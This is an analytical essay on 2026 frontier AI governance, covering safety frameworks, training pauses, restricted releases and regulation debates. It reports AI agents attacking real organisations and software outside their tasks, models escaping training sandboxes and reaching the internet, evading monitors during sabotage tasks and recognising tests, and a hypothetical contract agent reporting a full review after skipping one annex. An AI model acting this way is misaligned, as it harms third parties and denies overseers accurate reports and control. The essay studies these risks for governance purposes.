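The percentages partly reflect capability, because they count only attacks that succeed, and a weaker model with the same inclination would complete fewer. Skill is probably not the whole explanation, since AISI also found that Astra engaged in more unauthorised attack activity overall. AISI considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently. With the filters on, OpenAI's safeguards should block much of this activity, so 29.2% is a poor guide to what customers will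 experience.

Some evidence suggests that agents do such things outside simulations. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a test and found that agents had acted without authorisation against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, says that most of these incidents involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and a few involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

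In OpenAI's own simulation of 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI described it as better aligned. But AISI found that Astra completed unauthorised attacks more than four times as often. Both results could be right, because a model might behave better in ordinary coding and worse when it has a hacking task to finish. Socket, a security company, complains in its blog post *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the unfavourable outside findings, although the system card included them. A customer who read both OpenAI documents would still have to guess which result applied to its own work.

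Developers also have trouble interpreting their own tests. OpenAI warns that observing no failures does not prove a model reliable. It also found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, and that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors during sabotage tasks when researchers told it to. Transformer, a publication about AI, raises the possibility that Astra behaves well because it recognises the tests, and OpenAI reports more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra. These findings give deployers good reason to doubt a developer's assurances, but no better way to check them.

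### A law firm's contract-review agent

Imagine a law firm that uses an agent built on a hosted frontier model to review contracts when one company buys another. The agent reads each contract and its annexes, lists the risky clauses and drafts a report, which a lawyer edits. It handles 2,000 contracts a year.

The firm sees the contracts, the reports, the lawyers' corrections and a log of the files the agent opened. The developer has the weights, the training data, the rewards, the full written reasoning and test results from earlier versions, but it may know nothing about contract law.

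| Question | What the firm can do | What only the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent miss a clause? | Have a lawyer read the contract | Check whether training rewarded quick, confident answers |
| Did it do everything it reported? | Compare the report with the log | Read the full reasoning behind the report |
| Does it favour some companies? | Swap the names and run the contract again | Search the training data for a cause |
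| Has an update changed its behaviour? | Rerun old contracts | Test the new version before any customer has it |

Suppose a contract has 40 annexes and one file won't open. The agent reviews the other 39 and reports that it has reviewed the contract in full. The lawyer has no reason to doubt the report, although the log shows only 39 files. A firm that has read OpenAI's warning about omitted obstacles can have a simple program compare the number of annexes with the number of files in the log every time. The firm can do this without access to the weights, as long as somebody tells it what to look for.

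Favouritism would be harder to catch. Suppose that, because of something in its training, the agent flags a certain kind of clause in 90% of most suppliers' contracts but only 80% of one particular supplier's. The firm sees 30 of that supplier's contracts in a year and would expect 27 flags, but gets 24. An unbiased agent would flag 24 or fewer about 7% of the time, so if the firm deals with 20 suppliers of that size, one or two will look this suspicious by chance. The firm could find out whether the agent is biased by running the same contracts hundreds of times with the names swapped, but only if it already suspected that supplier and that clause.

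The firm can still make faults easier to detect. It can insert bad clauses into test contracts to see whether the agent finds them, and have another developer's model review a sample. It can also report strange results to the developer, which may be able to connect them with complaints from other customers.

### Whether tight permissions are enough

The firm might not need to understand the agent's tendencies if it can stop the agent from acting on them. An agent that can read only one client's folder, with no internet access or email, can't easily attack anyone's software, whatever its training inclines it to do. Willison found AISI's July incident entirely unsurprising, given that AISI had connected the agents to the open internet and turned off filters. A security specialist quoted by SecurityBrief UK recommends blocking internet access unless a task needs it, watching agents in real time,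 and assuming that any capable agent will test its limits. A deployer can follow this advice without knowing how the developer trained the model.

Restricting an agent's permissions works much better for actions than for advice. If an agent reviewing a contract leaves a dangerous clause out of its report, the lawyer passes the omission on to the client. No permission setting can prevent that, because writing the report is the agent's job.

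Tight permissions also make the agent less useful. The firm's agent could not look up a recent judgment, check a company's details in a public register or ask the other side for a missing annex. Those limits may be reasonable for a confidential takeover, but for routine work the firm will be tempted to allow more access, which brings back some of the risk.

The limits may fail. AISI built Zero Energy with help from a security company, yet a misconfigured router gave the models an easier route to protected systems than AISI had intended. AISI also warns that sandboxes and monitoring may become less reliable as models improve. But a firm's read-only folder is much simpler than a research network, so it is easier to set up correctly.

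A firm cannot change the model for anyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 firms each give the same model 2,000 tasks a year, and that it attempts something harmful in one task in 10,000. That makes 200 attempts a year. If one firm's permissions stop every attempt on its own system, 199.8 remain on average. If 900 firms do the same, 20 remain. Retraining that halved the tendency would leave 100, so permission limits across the whole industry could prevent more attempts than a modest improvement in the model. But no single firm can impose those limits on the others, and the remaining 20 attempts would all happen at firms with looser permissions. The model's host can still monitor those firms. OpenAI, for instance, monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever a customer's copy of Astra uses tools, however careless the customer is.

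## What developers do before release: capability thresholds and restricted access

Before a law firm can limit what an agent may access, the developer has decided whether to offer the model, to whom, and with which abilities. Many leading developers have published policies for these decisions, called safety frameworks. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

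### How a safety framework works

A developer names an ability that could lead to severe harm and sets a threshold for it. The developer then tests each new model against that threshold. If a model crosses it, the developer has to protect the weights better, add safeguards before release, or stop.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets fairly specific thresholds. OpenAI tracks an ability if the company can measure it and there is a plausible path from it to severe harm, which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be one that people couldn't cause in the same way without frontier AI, and be either immediate or impossible to put right. Three kinds of ability meet these conditions, and each has two thresholds: High, for models that make an existing danger significantly worse, and Critical, for models that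 create a new kind of danger.

| Ability | High: the model can | What High requires | Critical: the model can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Strong security; safeguards against misuse before release | Help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process itself |
| Cybersecurity | Automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | The same, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets |
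| AI self-improvement | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Strong security | Fully automate AI research, or keep up progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |

If a model reaches the Critical threshold in any of these areas, OpenAI must stop developing it until the company has specified safeguards and security that meet a Critical standard.

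OpenAI usually begins with automated tests. These can show that a model is well below a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has crossed it. Experts therefore then try to get the model to do the dangerous task. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document that explains how the company complies with new laws, treats any single result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, because someone with better tools may get more out of it later. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards. The company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees them.

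Other companies' levels don't correspond exactly to OpenAI's. A model that made it much easier for an unskilled person to produce a known biological weapon would be "critical" on Microsoft's scale, but OpenAI's Critical level in biology requires a new threat or full automation. Google DeepMind calls all its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels", including one for helping attackers with low to medium resources, which is closer to OpenAI's High. A claim that a model has reached a "critical" level is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which company's scale it uses.

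The companies also track different risks. Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI does not track manipulation in its *Preparedness Framework* and thinks monitoring after release will often deal with it better than tests beforehand. That is reasonable for influence campaigns, because their danger depends so much on who runs them, but it doesn't cover campaigns run on a copy of a model that OpenAI can't monitor.

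### Requirements during development

Rules that apply only at release don't cover models like OpenAI's Internal Model 1, so it matters whether a framework also covers development. In METR's comparison, nine of the twelve companies had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. Six had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for release, and Magic and NVIDIA only for development. METR counted only whether a policy included such a condition, so these figures don't show how strict the conditions are or whether a company would follow them.

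OpenAI's Critical level is the clearest example of a rule for development, because it applies whether or not the company plans to release the model. The High level covers development less fully. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already rated High in cybersecurity. High requires safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour before "large-scale internal deployment", but a security test may not count as deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company had focused its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered most dangerous, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. It also says that OpenAI will revise the *Preparedness Framework* to cover training and deployment together.

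By November, OpenAI had divided its work with a model into three stages, which were research, internal use and external release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. In research, when OpenAI knows least about a model's tendencies, it relies mostly on isolating and monitoring the model. Once employees use the model for practical work, the model has access to far more, and OpenAI depends more on it behaving well. These reviews provide much of the earlier testing METR had called for in January 2025, although OpenAI still decides whether a model passes.

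Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework, the version in METR's 2025 comparison, includes conditions for halting both release and development. It has separate thresholds for misuse, for automating AI research and for misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions). The last two could matter inside a company before it has any customers. Anthropic's earlier policy also had conditions for halting release and development, but in February 2026 the company replaced it with a version that relies less on fixed triggers.

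### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which could use it through a programme called Project Glasswing to look for software flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

A restricted release of this kind can help defenders, as Calif's discovery of the Java flaw showed. But the benefit depends on how quickly people fix the flaws the model finds. If the model finds thousands in a month and maintainers can fix only a few hundred, it helps defenders less than it might seem.

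OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that after several days of tests the company could not rule out that its new model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

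The *Preparedness Framework* requires a halt until OpenAI has specified Critical standards. On a strict reading, that might have meant stopping all work on Astra, but OpenAI let some training and testing continue under the new controls. This fits the framework if the new controls count as the Critical standard, or if "cannot rule out" does not yet mean that Astra has reached the threshold. Outsiders cannot tell which reading is right, because OpenAI wrote the rule, designed the controls and decided that they were enough.

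On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical. The model had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Some of these flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in the software that runs programs in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

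Experts then had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It built an attack that, when the browser opened a web file, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control. These results make the designation hard to dispute, at least for the first half of OpenAI's definition, which concerns finding and exploiting unknown flaws.

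OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber abilities restricted. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* explains that the public version would do defensive work, such as reviewing code for weaknesses, but would not write attacks. A small group of testers received the advanced functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through Daybreak, its programme for trusted security users.

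To prevent misuse by criminals, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably. It refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. A persistent attacker could still get through. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 59%. The host's filters and account bans should lower that chance considerably.

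To test whether Astra would attack something on its own, OpenAI gave Astra and Sol the hardest tasks from the test behind the Hugging Face incident, along with a tempting way to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break in during 56% of runs, and Astra never did. In AISI's simulation, however, Astra attacked software outside its task. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also states that a model of this kind must pass an alignment test before employees can use it, and that OpenAI encrypts the copies of the weights it saves during training.

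Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Someone using ChatGPT may be able to review the action and continue, but a task sent through the API stops. A false alarm could therefore leave a bank's overnight API job unfinished in the morning.

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, was also rated Critical in cybersecurity. According to thezvi's account of OpenAI's safety documentation, it was the first model the company had released with a High rating for AI self-improvement. That rating requires only strong security around the weights, so it did not oblige OpenAI to add special release safeguards.

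### Why restricted access is an upstream decision

Restricting access to Mythos or Astra looks much like a control at the point of use. The developer checks who the customer is, blocks some requests and closes some accounts. A bank does similar things when it decides which employees may use its lending model.

But the bank can only restrict its own system. It could apply to use Astra's advanced functions to test its network, and OpenAI might agree. Either way, the bank has no say in whether OpenAI also gives access to a dishonest security company or sells the full model to everyone, including criminals. The developer makes those decisions before anyone deploys the model.

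The choice also depends on information that only the developer has before release. A customer offered the finished product could not have removed Astra's safeguards and tested it against a well-protected browser, or compared it with a model still in training.

But restricting customers' access does little about theft or accidents inside the company. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), which summarises reporting by Axios, says employees of OpenAI and Anthropic found some unreleased models more capable and harder to control. It says one option under discussion was to keep future models inside the companies. Anthropic replied that keeping a system inside does not eliminate its risks. To reduce those risks, a developer has to change how it trains and uses the model, or stop for a while.

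### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused or delayed quite different parts of their work in 2026, and neither company stopped all development.

| Developer | What it paused or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the Hugging Face incident | Research runs in which a model could execute code or use tools with internet access | Until each type of work met new controls |
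| OpenAI, after the incident | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Internal work on Astra that did not meet the stricter rules | Until it met them |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, from November | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks |

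The two-week pause applied only to models intended for release, so it would not have covered Internal Model 1. OpenAI dealt with such internal models through its broader halt on runs that could execute code.

The September pause followed another escape, on 20 September, when a model in training exploited a mistake in the network settings and gained limited access to the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes the return to frontier training under stronger defences, did not appear until 23 October, so some work may have taken longer to restart.

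Before restarting, OpenAI asked groups of its strongest models to break out of the new environment. The models found ways to escape from well-protected virtual computers, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. OpenAI then decided to train its most advanced models without access to the live internet, using a large stored collection of web pages instead, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). The company also built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds, without relying on each project to have its own off switch.

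These measures are expensive. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitored. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that cutting data centres off from the internet would be worthwhile for a company acting alone, because research teams would practically have to move into them. But OpenAI later cut its training environment off from the internet, two weeks after Anthropic began restricting internet access for its newest models. So competition didn't prevent two rivals from adopting similar restrictions within a month, though both had recently had to admit that their agents had broken into other organisations.

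Anthropic says no incident prompted its November delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company moved staff to security work and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The time seems to have been useful, but it is hard to tell how useful without knowing how serious the issues were. The findings also mean that earlier models had been running on systems with many of those weaknesses.

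Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, recommended 60 to 90 days in the same essay. Even the longer wait would slow research only slightly if each model is a modest improvement. For example, if a new model let researchers work 10% faster, they would lose 1.4 days of progress by waiting 14 days and nine by waiting 90. The main benefit of waiting is the time to examine the model before it helps develop its successor. Two weeks is much better for this than the 24 hours Anthropic spent examining Mythos Preview before its staff began to use it.

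METR, which began assessing Anthropic's models and safety practices in the autumn, found that the models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If that is right, the time to set up such a waiting period is now, while the effect is still well short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical threshold. (The two figures have different baselines, so the comparison is rough.)

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

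Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once committed the company to pausing training if its models outgrew its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that situation. Anthropic (2026) dropped the commitment in version 3.0, published on 24 February. An early version of Mythos Preview became available to Anthropic's staff the same day, though the timing alone doesn't show that the two were connected.

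Under the new version, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. One goal was to build an automated system that finds ways round its biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026. A goal like this is specific enough for outsiders to notice if Anthropic misses it, but missing it would not oblige the company to stop training any model.

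Anthropic's main argument was that stopping alone would achieve little. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". If a careful company stops while others continue, frontier AI still advances, and less careful companies have more influence over it. The employee who led the revision writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old policy always let Anthropic change its key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that the commitments were firmer than that.

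thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counters that Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. People may have joined the company, or supported it, partly because they believed that commitment. A promise to stop is also most useful when stopping is costly, and rivals pulling ahead is the most predictable cost of all.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, takes a position between these. It says it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to retain a commitment it won't follow. It welcomes the risk reports but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

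That fear is plausible because developers do copy each other. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* cites Anthropic's policy as a parallel for some of its reports and Meta's as an influence on its criteria for tracking abilities. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company can start a "Race to the Top" by adopting good practices that rivals then feel pressure to match. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, other companies become more interested in it. If he is right, weaker practices can spread the same way.

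Since dropping the pledge, Anthropic has restricted Mythos and delayed its next model, so the change has not made it careless. But outsiders can no longer read the conditions for a pause in advance and complain if the company ignores them, as they could under the old policy. A voluntary delay starts and ends at the discretion of the company's leaders. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he doesn't specify a test result that would convince him of this.

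### Developers as judges of their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic each decide whether their own models have crossed a threshold, and both lose money when a threshold delays a release. They sometimes decide against their own interests. OpenAI, for example, rated Astra Critical and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

The more common problem may be vague wording. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch considered the 2025 version clearer than the previous one and welcomed its attention to misbehaviour during internal use, but found it underspecified because it generally didn't state how confident OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. A company can fully comply with such a policy and still release a model on weak evidence that its safeguards work.

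OpenAI has since acknowledged that it needs better evidence. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a developer should have to document why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. This documentation would follow the safety case, a structured argument that engineers use in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes the full standard as an aspiration, because new abilities can emerge at each step and an argument about the last model may not hold for the next.

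Developers' commitments remain weakest for internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has released, but it covers models used internally only "in some cases", when the danger is that a model might evade human oversight. It defines severe harm much more broadly than the *Preparedness Framework* does, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. The company therefore applies this lower threshold mainly to released models. For most risks from internal use, it relies on the *Preparedness Framework*, which it can change as it likes.

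Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, made a similar complaint about Anthropic. In a list quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he objected that the separate framework Anthropic wrote to comply with the law has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei answered by listing times the company had made real sacrifices, including delaying Mythos and aggressively filtering biological information. thezvi agrees that those decisions were sacrifices but thinks other considerations forced several of them. Amodei's examples are good evidence of the company's character so far, but they don't answer Calvin's objection, which was about what Anthropic is required to do.

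Outside evaluators could help. Amodei proposes that developers give them access like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. According to thezvi, METR questioned the method behind one of Anthropic's risk reports but agreed that the risk was low. However, the company invites the evaluators and can ignore their advice under a voluntary arrangement.

thezvi has a more basic objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei assumes that careful engineering and a moderate amount of caution can make the risks very small. If that is wrong, a company could meet every goal on its roadmap and still build something it cannot control. Nobody can settle that disagreement with the evidence from current models, but it explains why some critics are unimpressed by measures that would satisfy others.

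### How long restricted access helps

A restricted release protects the public only until someone else offers the same ability with fewer restrictions. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and less than five months later OpenAI had a model, Astra, that it rated Critical. The companies use different tests, so this doesn't prove that Astra had only just caught up, but it shows that no single developer could keep such abilities to itself for long. OpenAI restricted its model too, but another developer might not have, and the best open-weight models are only months behind.

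The developer may also loosen the restrictions itself. OpenAI always intended to give more defenders access to Astra's advanced functions, with good reason, since a hospital's security team can't use them without access. But each new user adds an account that an attacker could steal or an employee could misuse, so the risk grows with the number of users, as it does with gated downloads. OpenAI can, however, close an account once it notices the misuse.

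## Whether rules should apply to models, uses or companies

A developer that restricts a model voluntarily can lift the restriction at any time. A law could require some precautions, but lawmakers would first have to decide what the law applies to. A rule on models might require tests of any model above a certain size. A rule on uses might set conditions for AI in lending or hiring, whoever made the model. A rule on companies might require the largest developers to report how they guard their model weights and supervise their own AI agents.

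The case for giving developers duties of their own has four premises.

1. Some severe risks don't pass through any deployer.
2. Developers can reduce those risks.
3. The law should put a duty on whoever can reduce a risk at the least cost.
4. Lawmakers can aim duties on developers narrowly enough to avoid burdening everyone else.

If all four premises are true, developers should have some duties that deployers don't. Deployers would still need duties of their own, because they may know things the developer doesn't, as a bank knows its applicants. People who prefer to regulate use have challenged each premise.

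### Whether a model can do harm before anyone uses it

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to a proposal by Anderljung and colleagues to regulate frontier models. Howard points out that a model is a mathematical function that turns numbers into other numbers, and that it can affect the world only when someone connects it to a system that acts. He concludes that training a model can't be harmful in itself, and that the law should apply when someone uses the model, especially in a high-risk field such as medicine.

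The description is accurate, but developers now connect models to other computers during training and testing, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack. If that counts as use, Howard's principle still holds but no longer exempts development.

*Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes someone who hurts another person with a hammer but has no special rules for making hammers. The comparison works well for the criminal who used Claude Code to extort money from hospitals, but less well for the Hugging Face attack, because nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break in. In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht expects this problem to grow as agents become more independent, because it will be harder to tell whose instructions an agent was following. He also notes that product rules don't cover models a company uses only internally.

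So the first premise holds, but it covers a limited set of risks. Most of the harms that Perault wants the law to address, such as fraud and discrimination, involve someone using a product.

### What a model cannot know

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes the most careful argument against relying on developers. The paper argues that whether an output is dangerous usually depends on how someone uses it, and the model doesn't have that information.

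Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a file. The harm is in the file, which the model is never given. A model that refused to write any such email would also have to refuse to write ordinary business emails. Similarly, a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context himself. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask are about general biology, so the only way to ensure that a model doesn't help is to have it refuse all bioengineering requests.

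Narayanan and Kapoor limit this argument mainly to misuse and say it applies less strongly to accidents. They also recognise exceptions. Synthetic child sexual abuse material is harmful in any context, so developers should train models to refuse to make it. And a host that reviews hundreds of past requests from one account can judge the customer's intentions much better than a model can from a single request.

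The argument shows convincingly that trained refusals can't prevent all misuse. But a developer can encrypt its weights, or cut a test off from the internet, without guessing what any customer intends. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some precautions belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Agents have also changed the phishing example somewhat, because a model's host learns very little from one email but may see what a long task is for by watching an agent carry it out.

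Some also doubt that anyone can stop dangerous abilities from spreading. Howard predicted that people would steal or copy weights, and that volunteers could pool their home computers to train models over the internet. Stopping them would require surveillance of personal computers, which he considers far worse than the problem. Frontier training still takes huge numbers of specialised chips, so copying and open release are more pressing problems than volunteer training. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting access can delay the spread by a few months at most.

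Restricting access to a model can shut out legitimate users and still have only a limited effect on misuse. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, the US government required Anthropic in June 2026 to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone. A few weeks later Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and then published its weights. Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models at hacking, so the restriction may still have delayed some misuse.

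A well-isolated test environment protects outsiders from accidents inside a company for as long as the developer maintains it, regardless of what its competitors publish.

### Strengthening society's defences instead

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it matters which way of preventing a harm is cheapest, and they cite this principle when they propose that anyone who hosts a model should have to monitor and report misuse. But they think the best defences are usually outside the model. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, for example, stop phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, their overarching approach to catastrophic risks is resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They warn that drastic measures based on the fear of uncontrollable superintelligent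 AI would make things worse.

Their 2026 essay gives three reasons for distrusting such measures, according to a summary by Stephen Downes. The measures restrict people because of expected harms that haven't happened, limit the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible, and bypass the normal processes of government. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, notes that the pair are arguing against what they regard as overly aggressive safety laws, not against laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

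Howard applies the same idea to biology. If criminals could use a benchtop DNA printer to make a dangerous virus, securing every such printer would be a big job, but a much smaller one than controlling all the world's computers.

Unlike rules for developers, resilience works against models the law can't reach. A hospital that fixes a flaw in its network keeps out an attacker who uses a stolen model, a foreign open-weight model or no AI at all. This breadth can also change which measure is cheaper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer could prevent the theft of a model for $50 million, or 10,000 hospitals could each spend $20,000 on defences that would stop a thief from using it against them, for a total of $200 million. If theft were the only threat, it would be cheaper for the developer to act. But if the same defences also stop attacks from four other equally serious sources,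 they cost $40 million per source and are the better investment.

The calculation assumes that all 10,000 hospitals do the work. Downes reports that the essay treats this as the major objection to resilience, which requires far more people to act than restricting a few developers does. The Java flaw that Calif found is a good example, because some systems may keep it for years. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that defences outside the model place a great burden on the rest of society. They think developers have a moral duty to bear some of it, but see no legal tool that would make them do so.

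Defenders also need to know what to prepare for. Narayanan and Kapoor want red-teamers to give early warning of new kinds of attack, such as an AI system that can carry out a whole break-in by itself. They doubt that developers will search hard enough for such abilities, because a company that finds one but can't prevent its misuse must admit to knowingly releasing a dangerous product, so they would rather outsiders led the tests. But outsiders can't test an unreleased model unless the developer gives them access, so even a policy that relies mainly on resilience has a reason to require developers to provide it.

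Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favour rules for large developers, would also support massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure if dangerous abilities spread widely. They expect defenders to need frontier models for this work, so society would still have to decide how companies should develop those models.

*To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (Engler, 2022) proposes another way to make deployers responsible. Developers who sell models for high-risk uses such as hiring or medicine would have to hand over the model itself and documents about its training data. The deployer could then test and alter the model freely, and would take full legal responsibility for the result. This would have helped the bank find out why its lending model marked down certain applicants. But audits of models with planted faults suggest that having the weights doesn't guarantee finding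 a hidden tendency. Sending weights to thousands of companies would also give thieves thousands of places to steal them from. Engler concedes that his proposal does nothing about malicious use outside commerce and probably makes it mildly worse.

### Who bears the burden

Perault's strongest argument is that rules on development could reduce competition. Large companies can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to complicated rules, which start-ups can't do. If only a few companies are able to build models as a result, customers will have less choice. He notes that governments let people build on the basic protocols of the internet and email without special obligations, and punished those who used them to break the law. Laws against fraud, unfair trade practices and civil rights violations already apply to people who use AI. Governments could enforce these laws better by training prosecutors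 and helping agencies share information. Perault's article appeared on the website of a16z, a venture capital firm that has an interest in this debate because it invests in start-ups.

Howard worries that licensing AI models would concentrate power. Employees with full access to a powerful model can do far more with it than customers who get only a restricted service. Licensing would make this gap permanent, he argues, because newcomers would need permission to build a competing model. Whoever granted the licences could become extraordinarily powerful, and ambitious people would try to join the few companies with full access, or steal from them.

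These are serious objections to licensing and to bans on open release, but they are much weaker against a duty to report on security and internal use, which wouldn't stop anyone from building a model. The gap Howard describes can also arise without regulation, since Anthropic chose to limit Mythos Preview to selected organisations. If he is right that full access brings so much power, the public has more reason to know what companies do with it.

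Ball and Ramakrishnan reply to the complaint about burdens by comparing how many businesses each kind of rule affects. They count five to ten American companies at the frontier, while a rule on uses can apply to nearly every business in the country.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until mid-March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and users of AI to write risk management plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions could have a "material impact" on someone's access to a job, a loan, insurance, health care or several other services. They think such paperwork might be reasonable for a bank that uses AI to decide on loans. But the bill's definition of a decision also covered smaller choices made before the final one.

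Suppose a company advertises a job on social media. The site's algorithm affects who can apply by choosing who sees the advertisement, so the company might have to assess the algorithm before posting. It might also have to write an assessment if it drafted the job description with a chatbot. The company would have to answer technical questions that even AI researchers might struggle with. Some companies would give up on AI, and others would leave every decision about it to senior managers, which tends to slow useful experiments. The paper's example is a small business, and although the bill exempted small businesses that only used AI, the reasoning still applies to larger employers. At least a dozen states had bills with the same basic framework.

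HB 1709 shows how far a badly drafted rule on uses can reach, but a narrower rule could avoid the problem, for instance by covering only the final decision on a loan. Perault is also not asking for a rule like HB 1709. In *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, a 2024 post on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball distinguishes rules on use, which govern what people may do with AI, from rules on conduct, which apply whether or not people use AI. The EU's AI Act, for example, forbids most uses of AI to infer emotions at work or school, although a teacher may lawfully judge a pupil's mood by looking at her. Ball prefers rules on conduct because they change less often than technology does.

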